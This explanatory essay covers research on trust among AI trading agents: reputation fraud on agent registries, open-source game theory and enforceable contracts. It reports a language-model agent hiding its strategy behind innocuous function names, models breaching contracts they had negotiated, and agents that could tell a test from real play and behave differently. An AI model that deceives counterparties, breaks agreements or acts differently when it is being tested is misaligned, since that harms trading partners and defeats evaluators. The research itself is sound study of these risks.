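Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every identity and reputation entry on three networks up to 13 May 2026:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
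| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Feedback with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing flagged reviews | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most registrations are placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% of the agents never received a link to a description. The feedback also mixes incompatible scales. Some reviewers entered scores out of 5 or out of 100 in the rating field, and others entered revenue in dollars.

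The researchers flagged groups of reviewers whose accounts first received money from the same source. A common source doesn't prove common control, because an exchange or platform may fund accounts for many unrelated customers, so the flagged shares could include honest reviewers. But other evidence also suggests dishonest reviewing. Members of the largest groups worked through long lists of agents, reusing the same scores and tags, and one reviewer on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times. Among agents that also had other reviews, the flagged feedback raised the median Ethereum agent's score by 11 points but lowered the median score on BNB Smart Chain by 9.

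Manipulating a score is also very cheap. To lift an average of m over n ratings to a target t, using ratings of at most 100, an attacker needs about

**n(t − m)/(100 − t)**

top ratings. An agent with ten ratings averaging 80 needs ten more to reach 90, at a total cost of under three cents on Base. The median agent needs just one. And because the registry does not in fact cap ratings at 100, a single extreme value can move any average. One rating of about −155,000 would bring the most-rated agent, with 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, down to zero.

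Later counts are larger but show a similar pattern. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counted 386,665 identities and 527,270 feedback records on 26 networks by 3 August. BNB Smart Chain had 62% of the identities and 2% of the feedback, while Base had 10.5% of the identities and 79% of the feedback. *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which covers a different set of networks with data updated to 1 September 2026, found that 21,872 addresses had written all 505,567 feedback entries. On the Gnosis network, one address had written every entry.

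Shen and colleagues also found two patterns of mass registration. On BNB Smart Chain, 264,877 addresses had registered an average of about 1.2 agents each, which looks like people hoping for free tokens. On Avalanche, 54 addresses had registered an average of 33.5 each. Limiting registrations per address would not prevent the first pattern. Shen and colleagues say that registration fees do not prevent the second, and note that Ethereum, by far the most expensive network, still has 4.5 registrations per address. But this may only mean that the fees are too low, since an operator with 34 agents would have to pay a fee of 56 for each one.

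Little money is at stake in this market. Jin and colleagues found that the average payment in x402, a payment system that many of these agents use, was 5.5 cents. Among the agents whose income Xiong and colleagues could trace on Base, the median agent had received $0.70. These results are strong evidence against relying on an unfiltered ERC-8004 average, but they provide little evidence about marketplaces that verify their members and can expel them.

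### What the remedies cost honest newcomers

Measures that make reputations harder to fake also make it more difficult for new suppliers to establish themselves. For example, if a buyer ignores all unverified ratings, a new supplier has no way to build a record.

An entry fee of 56 for each new name removes the gain from defaulting and starting again, so buyers can trust newcomers at once. Friedman and Resnick point out that a fee in money is a transfer, whereas a slow registration process wastes everyone's time. But they also note that fees keep out people who expect to gain little. For example, a supplier whose parts, costs and profits are all a tenth the size earns 2 per order and expects 20 in total at d = 0.9. It would lose money by paying 56, although a fee of 5.6 would have been enough to keep it honest. A refundable deposit is less of a burden, but it still ties up money. Gatta and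 colleagues note that a larger stake deters cheating but makes honest operation more expensive.

**Probation.** Buyers might pay newcomers only on delivery, and only 50, the cost of making the part. A newcomer then makes no profit during probation and has little to steal. At d = 0.9, three such rounds cost it 54 in lost profit, which is less than the 56 needed, so probation has to last four rounds and costs 69. Honest newcomers lose this profit too, and they risk a buyer refusing to pay for a finished part.

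**Weighted ratings.** Xiong and colleagues recommend requiring evidence of a real transaction and making influence more expensive. Reviewers could stake money that they lose if a dispute goes against them, or ratings could count for more when the reviewer has paid more. Weighting by payment favours sellers that already have large customers. An operator can also buy from itself through a second account and lose only the fees. If fees are 2%, ten reviews backed by payments of 70 each cost it 14. Shen and colleagues examined one set of settlements totalling $130,171, most of which moved in a single day of such circular payments. Xiong and colleagues also suggest replacing the average with the median, which an attacker can control only by supplying about half the ratings. But flagged reviewers already supply over 90% of the feedback on Base and BNB Smart Chain.

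*AgentValve* (2026) guards against fake identities by capping a group of agents' influence at the total trust that honest agents outside the group have extended to its members. If those outsiders extend 100 units of trust, the group can use at most 100, whether it has one member or a thousand. A newcomer has no influence until an established agent risks trusting it.

If a track record belongs to the principal, the firm behind the agent, a new agent name doesn't erase it. But the firm has to give up some privacy, for example by showing a credential that names it. Friedman and Resnick propose a compromise in which a certifier gives each person one permanent pseudonym per marketplace, without revealing who they are. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) objects that proofs of personhood do not carry over to AI agents, which operators can copy at almost no cost. This rules out one pseudonym per agent, but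 a certifier could still issue one per principal if it can stop the same owner from applying through several shell companies.

Tying records to principals helps some newcomers. A manufacturer with twenty years of satisfied customers can launch a new agent that buyers trust on its first day. A start-up with no history still has to pay a fee, go through a probation period or put up a deposit.

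## Can agents commit by showing each other their code?

If the supplier's agent publishes a program that places the factory order whenever the 70 arrives, the buyer can pay a supplier it has never heard of. Only the supplier has to show its code, because the buyer pays first. When both sides can cheat at once, as in the dataset swap, each program's action has to depend on the other program, and it isn't obvious that the two programs will ever reach a decision.

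Game theorists call the study of such programs open-source game theory. Its main concept is program equilibrium. According to van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), Howard introduced the concept in 1988 and Moshe Tennenholtz formalised it in *Program equilibrium* (2004).

### Programs that read each other

In Tennenholtz's game, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other's source code as input and outputs "cooperate" or "defect". The players get the usual payoffs for those actions. A program equilibrium is a set of programs in which no player can gain by changing only their own program.

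Tennenholtz's own example, now usually called CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Take the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0:

1. If both players submit CliqueBot, the texts match, both programs cooperate and each player gets 3.
2. If one player switches to any other program, the texts no longer match, so the remaining CliqueBot defects.
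3. Against a defector, the player who switched gets 0 by cooperating or 1 by defecting. Both are less than 3, so switching doesn't pay.

In the ordinary game, a player who secretly decides to defect still benefits from the other's cooperation. When the players' programs can read each other's code, the decision to defect is visible there, and the other program responds to it before either player acts. Neither player needs a reputation or the prospect of another deal to have a reason to cooperate.

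Tennenholtz also proved what economists call a folk theorem. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) states it as follows: a program equilibrium can produce any feasible payoffs that give each player more than the other player could limit it to. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means each player gets more than 1.

But CliqueBot is very brittle. Cooper and colleagues point out that if someone else writes a slightly different version, the two defect on each other, even though both players meant to cooperate. Even an extra space can cause this. A buyer and a supplier also have different jobs to do, so their programs could not be identical. Each would have to check the other against an exact text agreed beforehand.

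### Cooperating on proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) presents programs that reason about each other's behaviour instead of comparing texts. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) analyses a version with limited computing resources called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". DupocBot searches every proof of up to k characters for one showing that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

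As long as the proof system proves only true statements, DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects. Its decision also doesn't depend on how the other program is worded. When two DupocBots meet, each cooperates only after proving that the other will, so the search seems bound to loop until it runs out of characters. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, and around 95% predicted defection.

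In fact both programs cooperate if k is large enough. The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. If a proof system can prove "if C has a proof, then C is true", it can also prove C itself. Let C be the statement "both programs cooperate". Leaving aside the limits on length, the argument runs as follows:

1. Anyone who reads the code can see that if C has a proof, then C is true, because each program would find the proof and cooperate.
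2. Logicians know how to construct a sentence S that refers to itself: "If S has a proof, then both programs cooperate."
3. Suppose S has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove "S has a proof". Combining this with S gives a proof of C.
4. By step 1, both programs then cooperate. So if S has a proof, both programs cooperate. But this is exactly the sentence S, which means that S now has a proof.
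5. By step 3, C has a proof too. Both searches find it and both programs cooperate.

The same logic can also lead to mutual defection. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Two CupodBots defect against each other, even though this rule looks friendlier, because "both defect" is now the self-fulfilling statement.

Results like these are easy to get wrong. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds the theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The work took about two months and 159,000 lines, most of them written by AI agents. It settled an open question about what happens when DupocBot plays CupodBot. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other and every proof into another proof of the same length, so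 the two programs must take opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and CupodBot cooperates. With the payoffs above, CupodBot, which cooperates by default, gets 0, and DupocBot, which defects by default, gets 5.

Duclaux and colleagues also found a mistake in Critch and colleagues' paper about a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other will defect". Critch and colleagues expected it to cooperate with a program that always cooperates, but it defects against everyone. If it found a proof of that statement, it would defect. "I cooperate" would then be false, and in logic an if-statement with a false first half counts as true. A proof of the statement would therefore make it true, and by Löb's theorem this means that a proof exists. Specialists misjudged a program of only a few lines, so a buyer's agent should be wary of trusting its first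 reading of a supplier's code.

Duclaux and colleagues settled 69 of the 78 possible pairings among twelve programs, counting each program against itself. The nine undecided pairings involve an action that a program takes because its search for a proof has failed. Proving that no proof of k characters exists may itself take more than k characters, and how many more is an open problem in logic.

DupocBot's exhaustive search is also impractically slow, because the time it takes grows exponentially with the length of the proof. But Critch and colleagues note that two DupocBots would finish in a fraction of a second if the right proof came first in their lists. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so a supplier's agent could send a proof along with its code. DupocBot would refuse to cooperate even with an honest supplier if the supplier's code was too tangled to analyse.

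### Cooperating on a simulation

A program can also predict another by running it. But if two programs both follow the rule "run the other program and copy what it does", they never finish, because each simulation starts another one. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability e, and otherwise simulates the other program's response to it and copies that.

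Every simulation now has a chance e of being the last, so the chain has 1/e programs on average, or ten if e is 0.1. When two copies meet, the last program in the chain cooperates outright, each earlier one copies that move, and both players always get 3.

A program that always defects gets 5 with probability e and 1 otherwise, which averages

**5e + (1 − e) = 1 + 4e.**

This is no better than 3 as long as e is at most 0.5. But a program that defects only some of the time can do better than one that always defects. If it cooperates with probability q, Oesterheld's program cooperates with probability e + (1 − e)q, and the first program's average payoff works out at

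**1 + 4e + (3 − 5e)q − (1 − e)q².**

At e = 0.4 and q = 0.8 this comes to 3.016, so defecting occasionally is slightly better than never defecting. If programs can randomise, e must be at most 1/3 to rule out every such deviation.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. The probability e corresponds to the chance that a repeated game ends, and 1 − e to the discount factor d, so agents making a single deal have the incentives they would have in a repeated game.

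Two firms can cooperate even if they choose different methods. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that if one submits the simulating program and the other a proof-based program like DupocBot, they cooperate and neither gains by switching programs.

The method works less well in larger groups. With three players, each program has to simulate two others, and Cooper and colleagues calculate that each simulation starts 2 − 2e new ones on average. When e is below 0.5, that is more than one, so the simulations can multiply forever.

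Simulation also works only if a program cannot tell a simulation from the real game. If it could, it would cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game, and get 5 every time. Duclaux and colleagues similarly argue that testing AI systems from the outside deters cheating only if an agent cannot tell a test from the real thing.

### Too many equilibria

CliqueBot, DupocBot and Oesterheld's program are all conditional commitments, meaning that what each side commits to do depends on what the other commits to. Stated in plain words, such commitments may not determine what happens. Bastianello and Ismail (2021), in *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, give the example of two people who each say "I go on vacation if you go". Their statements are consistent with both going and with both staying home. If one of them instead commits to go when the other stays and stay when the other goes,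 no outcome is consistent with both commitments. "I'll pay if you deliver" and "I'll deliver if you pay" likewise leave open whether any trade takes place.

Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet (2010) dealt with this by letting players choose from a set of commitment devices that always produce a definite outcome. They proved a folk theorem showing that two players can use these devices to sustain any outcome in which each gets at least what it could secure on its own. For the buyer's machine part, that includes every price from 50 to 100.

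The theorem gives no reason to expect one of these prices over another. A supplier's agent might publish a program that refuses anything below 90, while the buyer's agent publishes one that refuses anything above 60. Each is trying to get the equilibrium it prefers, but they can't agree on a price, so they lose the whole surplus of 50. More players make the problem worse. Bastianello and Ismail show that with four or more players, any outcome can be an equilibrium if incompatible commitments leave everyone with the worst possible payoff.

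Duclaux and colleagues studied which equilibrium a population of programs would reach, using eight programs, including DupocBot and CupodBot, and a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. The full set of equilibria has 21 corner points: 16 with full cooperation, four with full defection, and one in which both sides cooperate 61% of the time. They then simulated populations in which programs that earn more than average become more common. All 1,000 random starting populations ended in full cooperation, and DupocBot survived in every one. When they added two programs designed to defect against a single chosen target, the share of populations ending in full cooperation fell to 97.5%.

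This is encouraging for the Prisoner's Dilemma, where one outcome is clearly best for the two players together. It gives little guidance on prices, because selling a part at 60 creates the same surplus as selling it at 90, and the price only changes how the buyer and seller divide it.

### How much does the other side need to see?

Few firms would publish their agent's entire code. Duclaux and colleagues therefore modelled partial transparency, in which a program receives only a probability for each of the eight programs it might be facing. It adds up the probabilities of those it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total reaches a threshold, called its caution.

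They measured transparency as the share of the uncertainty about the other program that the signal removes. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes three bits of information, so a transparency of 0.48 corresponds to about 1.4 bits. With signals based on how similarly programs behave, full cooperation became possible at these levels:

| Caution | Lowest transparency that allows full cooperation |
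|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 |

The change from defection to cooperation is abrupt. At a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium is mutual defection when transparency is 0.47, and every simulated population reaches full cooperation when it is 0.48. The exact thresholds depend on the choice of programs and signals. With signals based on the similarity of the code itself, for example, a transparency of only 0.07 was enough at a caution of 0.5. In both cases, programs that didn't require certainty could cooperate without full transparency. But a program that acts on probabilities can be wrong about its opponent, so DupocBot's guarantee against exploitation no longer holds.

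The content of the signal also matters. Suppose each player can replace its program with one that acts differently but looks the same to the other side. Duclaux and colleagues prove that the possible outcomes, leaving aside randomised choices of program, are then exactly those of the ordinary game. The other side can't respond to a swap it can't see, so a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma has no reason not to defect. A supplier could publish 90% of its agent's code and still give the buyer no assurance, if the missing 10% determines whether the agent delivers.

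### Language models as readers and writers of code

Until recently, hardly anyone could get ordinary programs to commit by showing each other their code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code. The top three finishers ignored their opponents' code and played randomly.

Language models are better at reading programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) asked models whether each of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with comments and class names removed, and 84% with the remaining names scrambled too. Models were less accurate on programs that use randomness. Current models are much stronger than o4-mini and would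 probably do better.

An accuracy of 88% is enough for the buyer, who needs at least a 70% chance of delivery, only if enough suppliers' programs deliver in the first place. Suppose the buyer's agent judges honest and dishonest programs equally well. If half of all suppliers' programs deliver, a program the agent approves will deliver 88% of the time, and the buyer should pay. If only one in five delivers, that figure drops to 65%, and the buyer shouldn't pay. A dishonest supplier would also write its code to mislead the agent, which the benchmark's programs were not designed to do.

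A second experiment included attempts at deception. Agents running on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. They then saw the results and the opponent's code and rewrote their own, repeating this for ten generations in each of ten runs. Every program played either ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma or the Coin Game, in which a player can gain one point by taking a coin that makes the other player lose two. The researchers told some agents simply to maximise their score, some to do so as cooperatively as possible, and some to deceive where it helped.

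One deceptive agent planned a program to predict its opponent's next move and told the coding step to hide this behind harmless-looking function names. On average, though, deceptive agents did not earn much more than their opponents, and agents told to cooperate lost only moderately to the other types.

This should not be credited to programs reading each other's code, which they did most in the first generation and sharply less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents settled on simple rules such as tit for tat, which respond to the opponent's moves. Repeated play gives agents a reason to cooperate even when nobody can see any code, so the experiment is better evidence about language models in long relationships than about commitment in a single deal. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also modelled which type of agent would spread. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, populations made up entirely of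 cooperative agents and entirely of deceptive ones were both stable, so the problem of many equilibria remained.

In a smaller test, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar code, with no text agreed in advance. Over ten runs of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves, whereas separately written CliqueBots would almost certainly have defected every time. But the prompt suggested tit for tat as a fallback, so the similarity check may explain only part of the cooperation.

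Glass replaced code with short strategy documents in plain English. In his game, a language model reads both players' documents and decides, on behalf of the first player, whether to share a sum of money equally or take all of it. Of nine strategies, one that shares with anyone who would share with it scored highest, and one that always takes scored lowest. With a pot of 60, a player gained about five times as much from receiving a share as it lost by giving one, which favoured cooperation.

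Plain English solves CliqueBot's problem with wording, but Glass notes that the model sometimes misreads a cooperative strategy. His design also relies on a neutral model to carry out every document. In a real trade, the supplier's own model would carry out its published strategy and might depart from it, as the models in Shi and colleagues' games departed from their announcements.

### Is it the code that runs?

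A supplier can publish an honest program and run a different one. Signatures and hashes make changes to the published code detectable, but they don't show what is running on the supplier's server. Special hardware can provide evidence of that through attestation. Without such evidence, the supplier can swap programs undetected, so publishing the code is not a binding commitment.

The program also has to control what it promises, which is easier for a payment or a dataset than for a machine part.

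Neural networks raise a further difficulty, because an agent can see another's network without understanding it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a network's parameters as numbers that other agents cannot interpret. Source code is easier to read, although no method can verify the behaviour of every program. Duclaux and colleagues also see a wide gap between their small programs and large language models, and hope that research into the internal workings of models will help to close it.

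If the supplier's agent runs on a language model, the buyer could in principle run a copy of it on the proposed deal many times and count how often it delivers. The supplier would have to hand over the model and its private instructions, which most suppliers would refuse to do. The copy would also have to be unable to recognise the test, which nobody could easily guarantee.

It is more practical to put the promise in a short program that controls the money than in the language models themselves. The models can negotiate the terms and then pass them to the program. The buyer's agent has to understand only that program, provided it runs where the supplier cannot change it.

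## What do enforceable contracts change?

Suppose the buyer's agent and the supplier's agent accept a contract that a court, or a short program that controls the money, will reliably enforce. The supplier's history and intentions then matter much less, because the contract changes what the supplier earns from each choice.

### How large must the fine be?

Take the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and add a contract under which a player who defects pays a fine f to the other. If both defect, the fines cancel out:

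| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | f, 5 − f |
| **Defect** | 5 − f, f | 1, 1 |

Against a cooperator, defecting now yields 5 − f, which is less than the 3 from cooperating if f is above 2. Against a defector, cooperating yields f and defecting yields 1, so a fine above 1 makes cooperating better. Any fine above 2 therefore makes cooperation the best choice whatever the other player does.

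A fine that is too small can create a new conflict. At f = 1.5, a player earns more by defecting against a cooperator (3.5 instead of 3) and by cooperating with a defector (1.5 instead of 1). Each player then wants to be the one who defects and pays the fine.

Enforcement may also miss some breaches. If it punishes a breach against a cooperator only with probability q, defecting pays 5 − qf on average, so f must exceed 2/q. That is 2.5 when q is 0.8 and 20 when q is 0.1. If enforcement also fines cooperators by mistake with probability e, the condition becomes

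**f > 2/(q − e).**

When q and e are equal, no fine works, because a cheat is no more likely to pay it than an honest player.

The contract has to bind both players. Suppose each could only bind itself, by promising to pay a fine if it defects. If only one player promised, it would cooperate, and the other would defect and get 5. Each would rather leave the promising to the other, so they face the same dilemma over whether to promise. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a general result of this kind, proved by Jackson and Wilkie in 2005, that payments players promise unilaterally do not produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A contract avoids the problem by taking effect only if both accept it. If one player refuses, neither is bound, so both defect and the player who refused gets 1 instead of 5.

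### Contracts between learning agents

*Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) applies this idea to reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Before play starts, one agent proposes a contract, which is a rule for moving reward between agents depending on the state of the game and the actions they take. The others can accept or refuse, and if any of them refuses, they all play the original game.

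A contract's transfers add up to zero, so it creates no reward of its own. It doesn't forbid any action either. An agent can still defect, but the transfer then happens automatically, so the design has no concept of "breaking" a contract. In the paper's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gains only 1 by defecting against a cooperator, so a fine of 1.5 is enough to deter it.

Their main theorem covers games whose state changes with the agents' actions. If everyone can observe the states and actions, and the space of possible contracts is rich enough, then every subgame-perfect equilibrium is socially optimal, meaning it yields the highest possible total reward. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, no agent could do better by changing only its own strategy from any point in the game, including points that play never reaches.

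The proof is easiest to follow in the buyer's trade. Suppose the buyer's agent makes the proposal:

1. It looks for the plan with the largest total gain. Here the supplier makes and delivers the part, for a surplus of 50.
2. It attaches a transfer to any departure from the plan, large enough that departing never pays.
3. It adds a payment for signing, so that the supplier does no worse than it would without a contract. The supplier would otherwise earn nothing, so it is enough to cover the production cost of 50.
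4. It keeps the rest, which is the whole surplus of 50.

The proposer keeps everything above what the others would have had anyway, so it earns less from a contract that wastes part of the surplus. This is why the theorem covers every equilibrium, whereas the folk theorems for programs that read each other show only that good outcomes are possible.

The conditions for the result come from the same steps. Step 2 works only if the contract can detect who departed from the plan, and steps 2 and 3 both require a contract space that includes the right transfers. The argument also requires that only one agent can propose contracts. Christoffersen and colleagues give an example in which the result fails because several agents may propose. Outside a simulation, the agents must also be able to pay the transfers.

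Learning agents may fail to find a good equilibrium even when one provably exists. An agent that tries a good contract early in training may see poor results, because no agent has yet learned how to behave under it. To address this, the researchers' training method, MOCA, has agents first practise under many contracts and only then learn which ones to propose and accept. The researchers tested MOCA in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a public goods game and three simulations: Harvest, where over-picking destroys a shared crop; Cleanup, where someone has to remove pollution before food will grow; and Emergency Merge, where cars have to let an ambulance through. In groups of up to eight agents, contracts moved selfish learners towards the social optimum.

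Wyse and colleagues point out that these agents bargained only over the parameter of a fixed contract, such as the size of a payment for a specified action. Someone had already decided which actions the contract should reward. Yocum and colleagues extended the approach to language-model agents in 2023. *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024) added a theorem for agents that cannot observe everything.

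### Learning to propose and accept commitments

Agents can also commit to actions directly, without transfers. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which, each round, every agent proposes an action for itself, sees all the proposals, and then decides whether to commit to the joint plan. If all the agents commit, the environment carries out the plan. Otherwise, they all choose their actions freely.

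Each agent learns what to propose, when to commit and how to act when there is no agreement. The training method calculates how a change in an agent's proposal affects the others' willingness to commit, and how their commitment affects that agent's reward. An optional penalty discourages proposals that would leave any agent worse off than it would be without an agreement.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents learned to propose and commit to mutual cooperation, and to defect whenever there was no agreement. They still learned this when each agent had to estimate the others' strategies, although learning was less steady. Agents trained independently ended in mutual defection, and so did agents trained with MOCA. Zhu and colleagues attribute MOCA's result to the lack of a hand-made contract space. Because they were testing a rival to their own method, the result is better evidence of how much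 MOCA depends on its set-up than of which method is better.

One of their games closely resembles buying and selling. In each round, a player can give up 1 so that the other gains 2. No deal within a single round benefits both players, so agents that could commit only one round ahead would never agree. When Zhu and colleagues allowed commitments over several rounds, the agents learned to take turns, which gives each a net gain of 1 every two rounds. The buyer's trade has the same structure. Paying costs the buyer 70 and producing costs the supplier 50, so both will want a contract only if it covers both steps.

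In public goods games with 2, 3, 5 and 10 players, agents trained with the penalty agreed on a joint plan more than 99% of the time. But these agents had trained together in the same game, whereas trading agents come from different companies and may meet only once.

### Four mechanisms compared

In CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues compared several ways of getting agents that had not trained together to cooperate. Six language models played four games. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, with and without reasoning. The researchers prompted each model to maximise its own points, without naming the games. The models made more than 50,000 decisions, in every possible match-up.

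- In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 2 each and mutual defection 1 each.
- In this version of Public Goods, three players each put 1 or nothing into the shared pot, which again grows by half.
- In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, the cheaper seller gets its own price plus 2 and the other gets that price minus 2, so each wants to undercut the other.
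- In the Trust game, one player decides whether to invest while the other decides whether to share the returns. Investing and sharing pays 10 each. If the second player keeps everything, it gets 20 and the investor gets 0.

With no mechanism, the newer models almost always defected, with or without reasoning. Only GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, though it contributed in about a fifth of its Public Goods decisions.

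The researchers then changed the rules. Under repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round and saw the last three rounds. Under reputation, players met new partners and saw either just each partner's record or also the records of that partner's earlier partners. Under mediation, players could let a mediator decide for them according to a published plan, such as "cooperate for everyone if everyone delegates, and defect otherwise". Under contracts, players agreed on payments that depended on their actions.

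In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 the payoff when everyone cooperates:

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public Goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Reputation, partner only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Reputation, longer chain | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
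| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Contracts did best on average, mostly because of the Public Goods game. In the Trust game, which is the most like paying a supplier in advance, repetition and mediation both did slightly better. A high score in the Traveler's Dilemma is not good for everybody, since the sellers' customers would call it price-fixing.

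The poor results for reputation are a reason to be cautious about relying on track records. Models cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record at all. In extra tests on the Prisoner's Dilemma, reputation tended to work better when future rounds were less likely, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The models' choices do not seem to have depended on the future value of a good reputation.

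Under the other mechanisms, the models mostly explained their choices by citing their own payoff and what the others would rationally do. So contracts produced cooperation among models still pursuing their own interests.

### Who writes the contract, and who accepts it?

In CoopEval, each model designed a contract, the players voted for every proposal they approved of, and the winner took effect only if all of them then accepted it. CoopEval tested whether each proposal made cooperating at least as good as any other choice, whatever the other players did. The contracts passed 94% of the time in Public Goods and 81% in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Trust game, most models succeeded only 50% to 67% of the time, and Claude succeeded 83% of the time. The second player in that game gains 10 by keeping the returns, so a contract has to charge that player more than 10 for doing so.

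A group often needs only one good proposal. In most games, at least one proposal won every player's approval 70% to 90% of the time, though contracts in the Trust game were an exception. Players then accepted the winning contract even more often. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to a good mediator, which explains much of the gap between mediation and contracts.

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what happens when users switch to models that earn more. Without a mechanism, the average payoff fell from 0.07 to 0.02 as the more cooperative models disappeared. With repetition it rose to 0.99, and with mediation or contracts to about 1.00. The design did not allow this calculation for reputation. The models did not learn during this process. Weaker ones became rare, and the capable ones that remained cooperated about as well through repetition as through contracts. Contracts therefore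 helped most in the mixed population, which is the kind an agent trading with strangers is likely to meet.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all of these mechanisms can support cooperation in equilibrium, but rejecting the contract and defecting is also an equilibrium. Christoffersen and colleagues could rule out such outcomes because a single agent made the offer. Contracts can also be too complicated for weak models. In the game Stag Hunt, where both players do best by choosing the same ambitious option, contracts were the only mechanism that failed to get GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B to choose it.

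### The same agents without enforcement

In CoopEval, software moved the points automatically. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026) studies contracts that the parties must carry out themselves. In its simulation, a customer and a caterer negotiate a supply contract in plain English and then perform it over several weeks, with changing prices, spoiled stock and lost deliveries. Language models broke their contracts with cooperative counterparties in 16% to 90% of episodes, and did so even when the terms were easy to meet.

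Prompts that told the agents not to breach, or that described institutional incentives against it, cut the breach rate to between 2.8% and 13.1%. The agents also earned much less, presumably in part because they gave up the profits from cheating. A rate of 13.1% would be low enough for the buyer to pay in advance, but the buyer cannot see how the supplier has prompted its agent.

Enforcement does not improve a contract's terms, so if a contract leaves one party worse off, enforcing it ensures that party takes the loss. In one setting with a lot of uncertainty, only three of nine pairings of models negotiated terms that benefited both sides.

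### Actions that the contract cannot see

A contract can attach payments only to what someone can observe. Haupt and colleagues prove that a richer set of contracts raises welfare even when agents see only part of what happens, but their guarantee of socially optimal behaviour requires full observation.

In the buyer's trade, the supplier can save 30 by using inferior steel, which the buyer cannot see. Suppose a laboratory test rejects 60% of inferior parts and 5% of good ones, and the supplier pays a fine whenever a part fails. To deter the supplier from using inferior steel, the fine has to exceed 30/(0.60 − 0.05), or about 55. An honest supplier would then pay about 2.7 per order on average, out of a profit of 20.

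If the test wrongly rejects 30% of good parts, the fine has to be 100 and an honest supplier pays an average of 30 per order in fines, so it would refuse to sell at 70. The two can still trade at a price of 80 or more, which the buyer can afford because it receives the fines. An unreliable test therefore need not prevent trade between parties that care only about averages, but it does exclude suppliers that cannot pay 100 when a good part fails.

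### Refusal and bargaining power

When an agent refuses a voluntary contract, the outcome depends on whether the others go ahead without it. In CoopEval's Public Goods game, if all three players contribute, they get 1.5 each. If two sign a contract to contribute and the third stays out, the two get 1 each and the third gets 2. Each player would therefore like to stay out while the others sign. Requiring everyone to accept removes this temptation, because a single refusal cancels the contract and everyone gets 1.

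The drawback is that one stubborn or faulty agent can block the deal. If ten agents each independently accept a good contract 95% of the time, all ten accept it only about 60% of the time.

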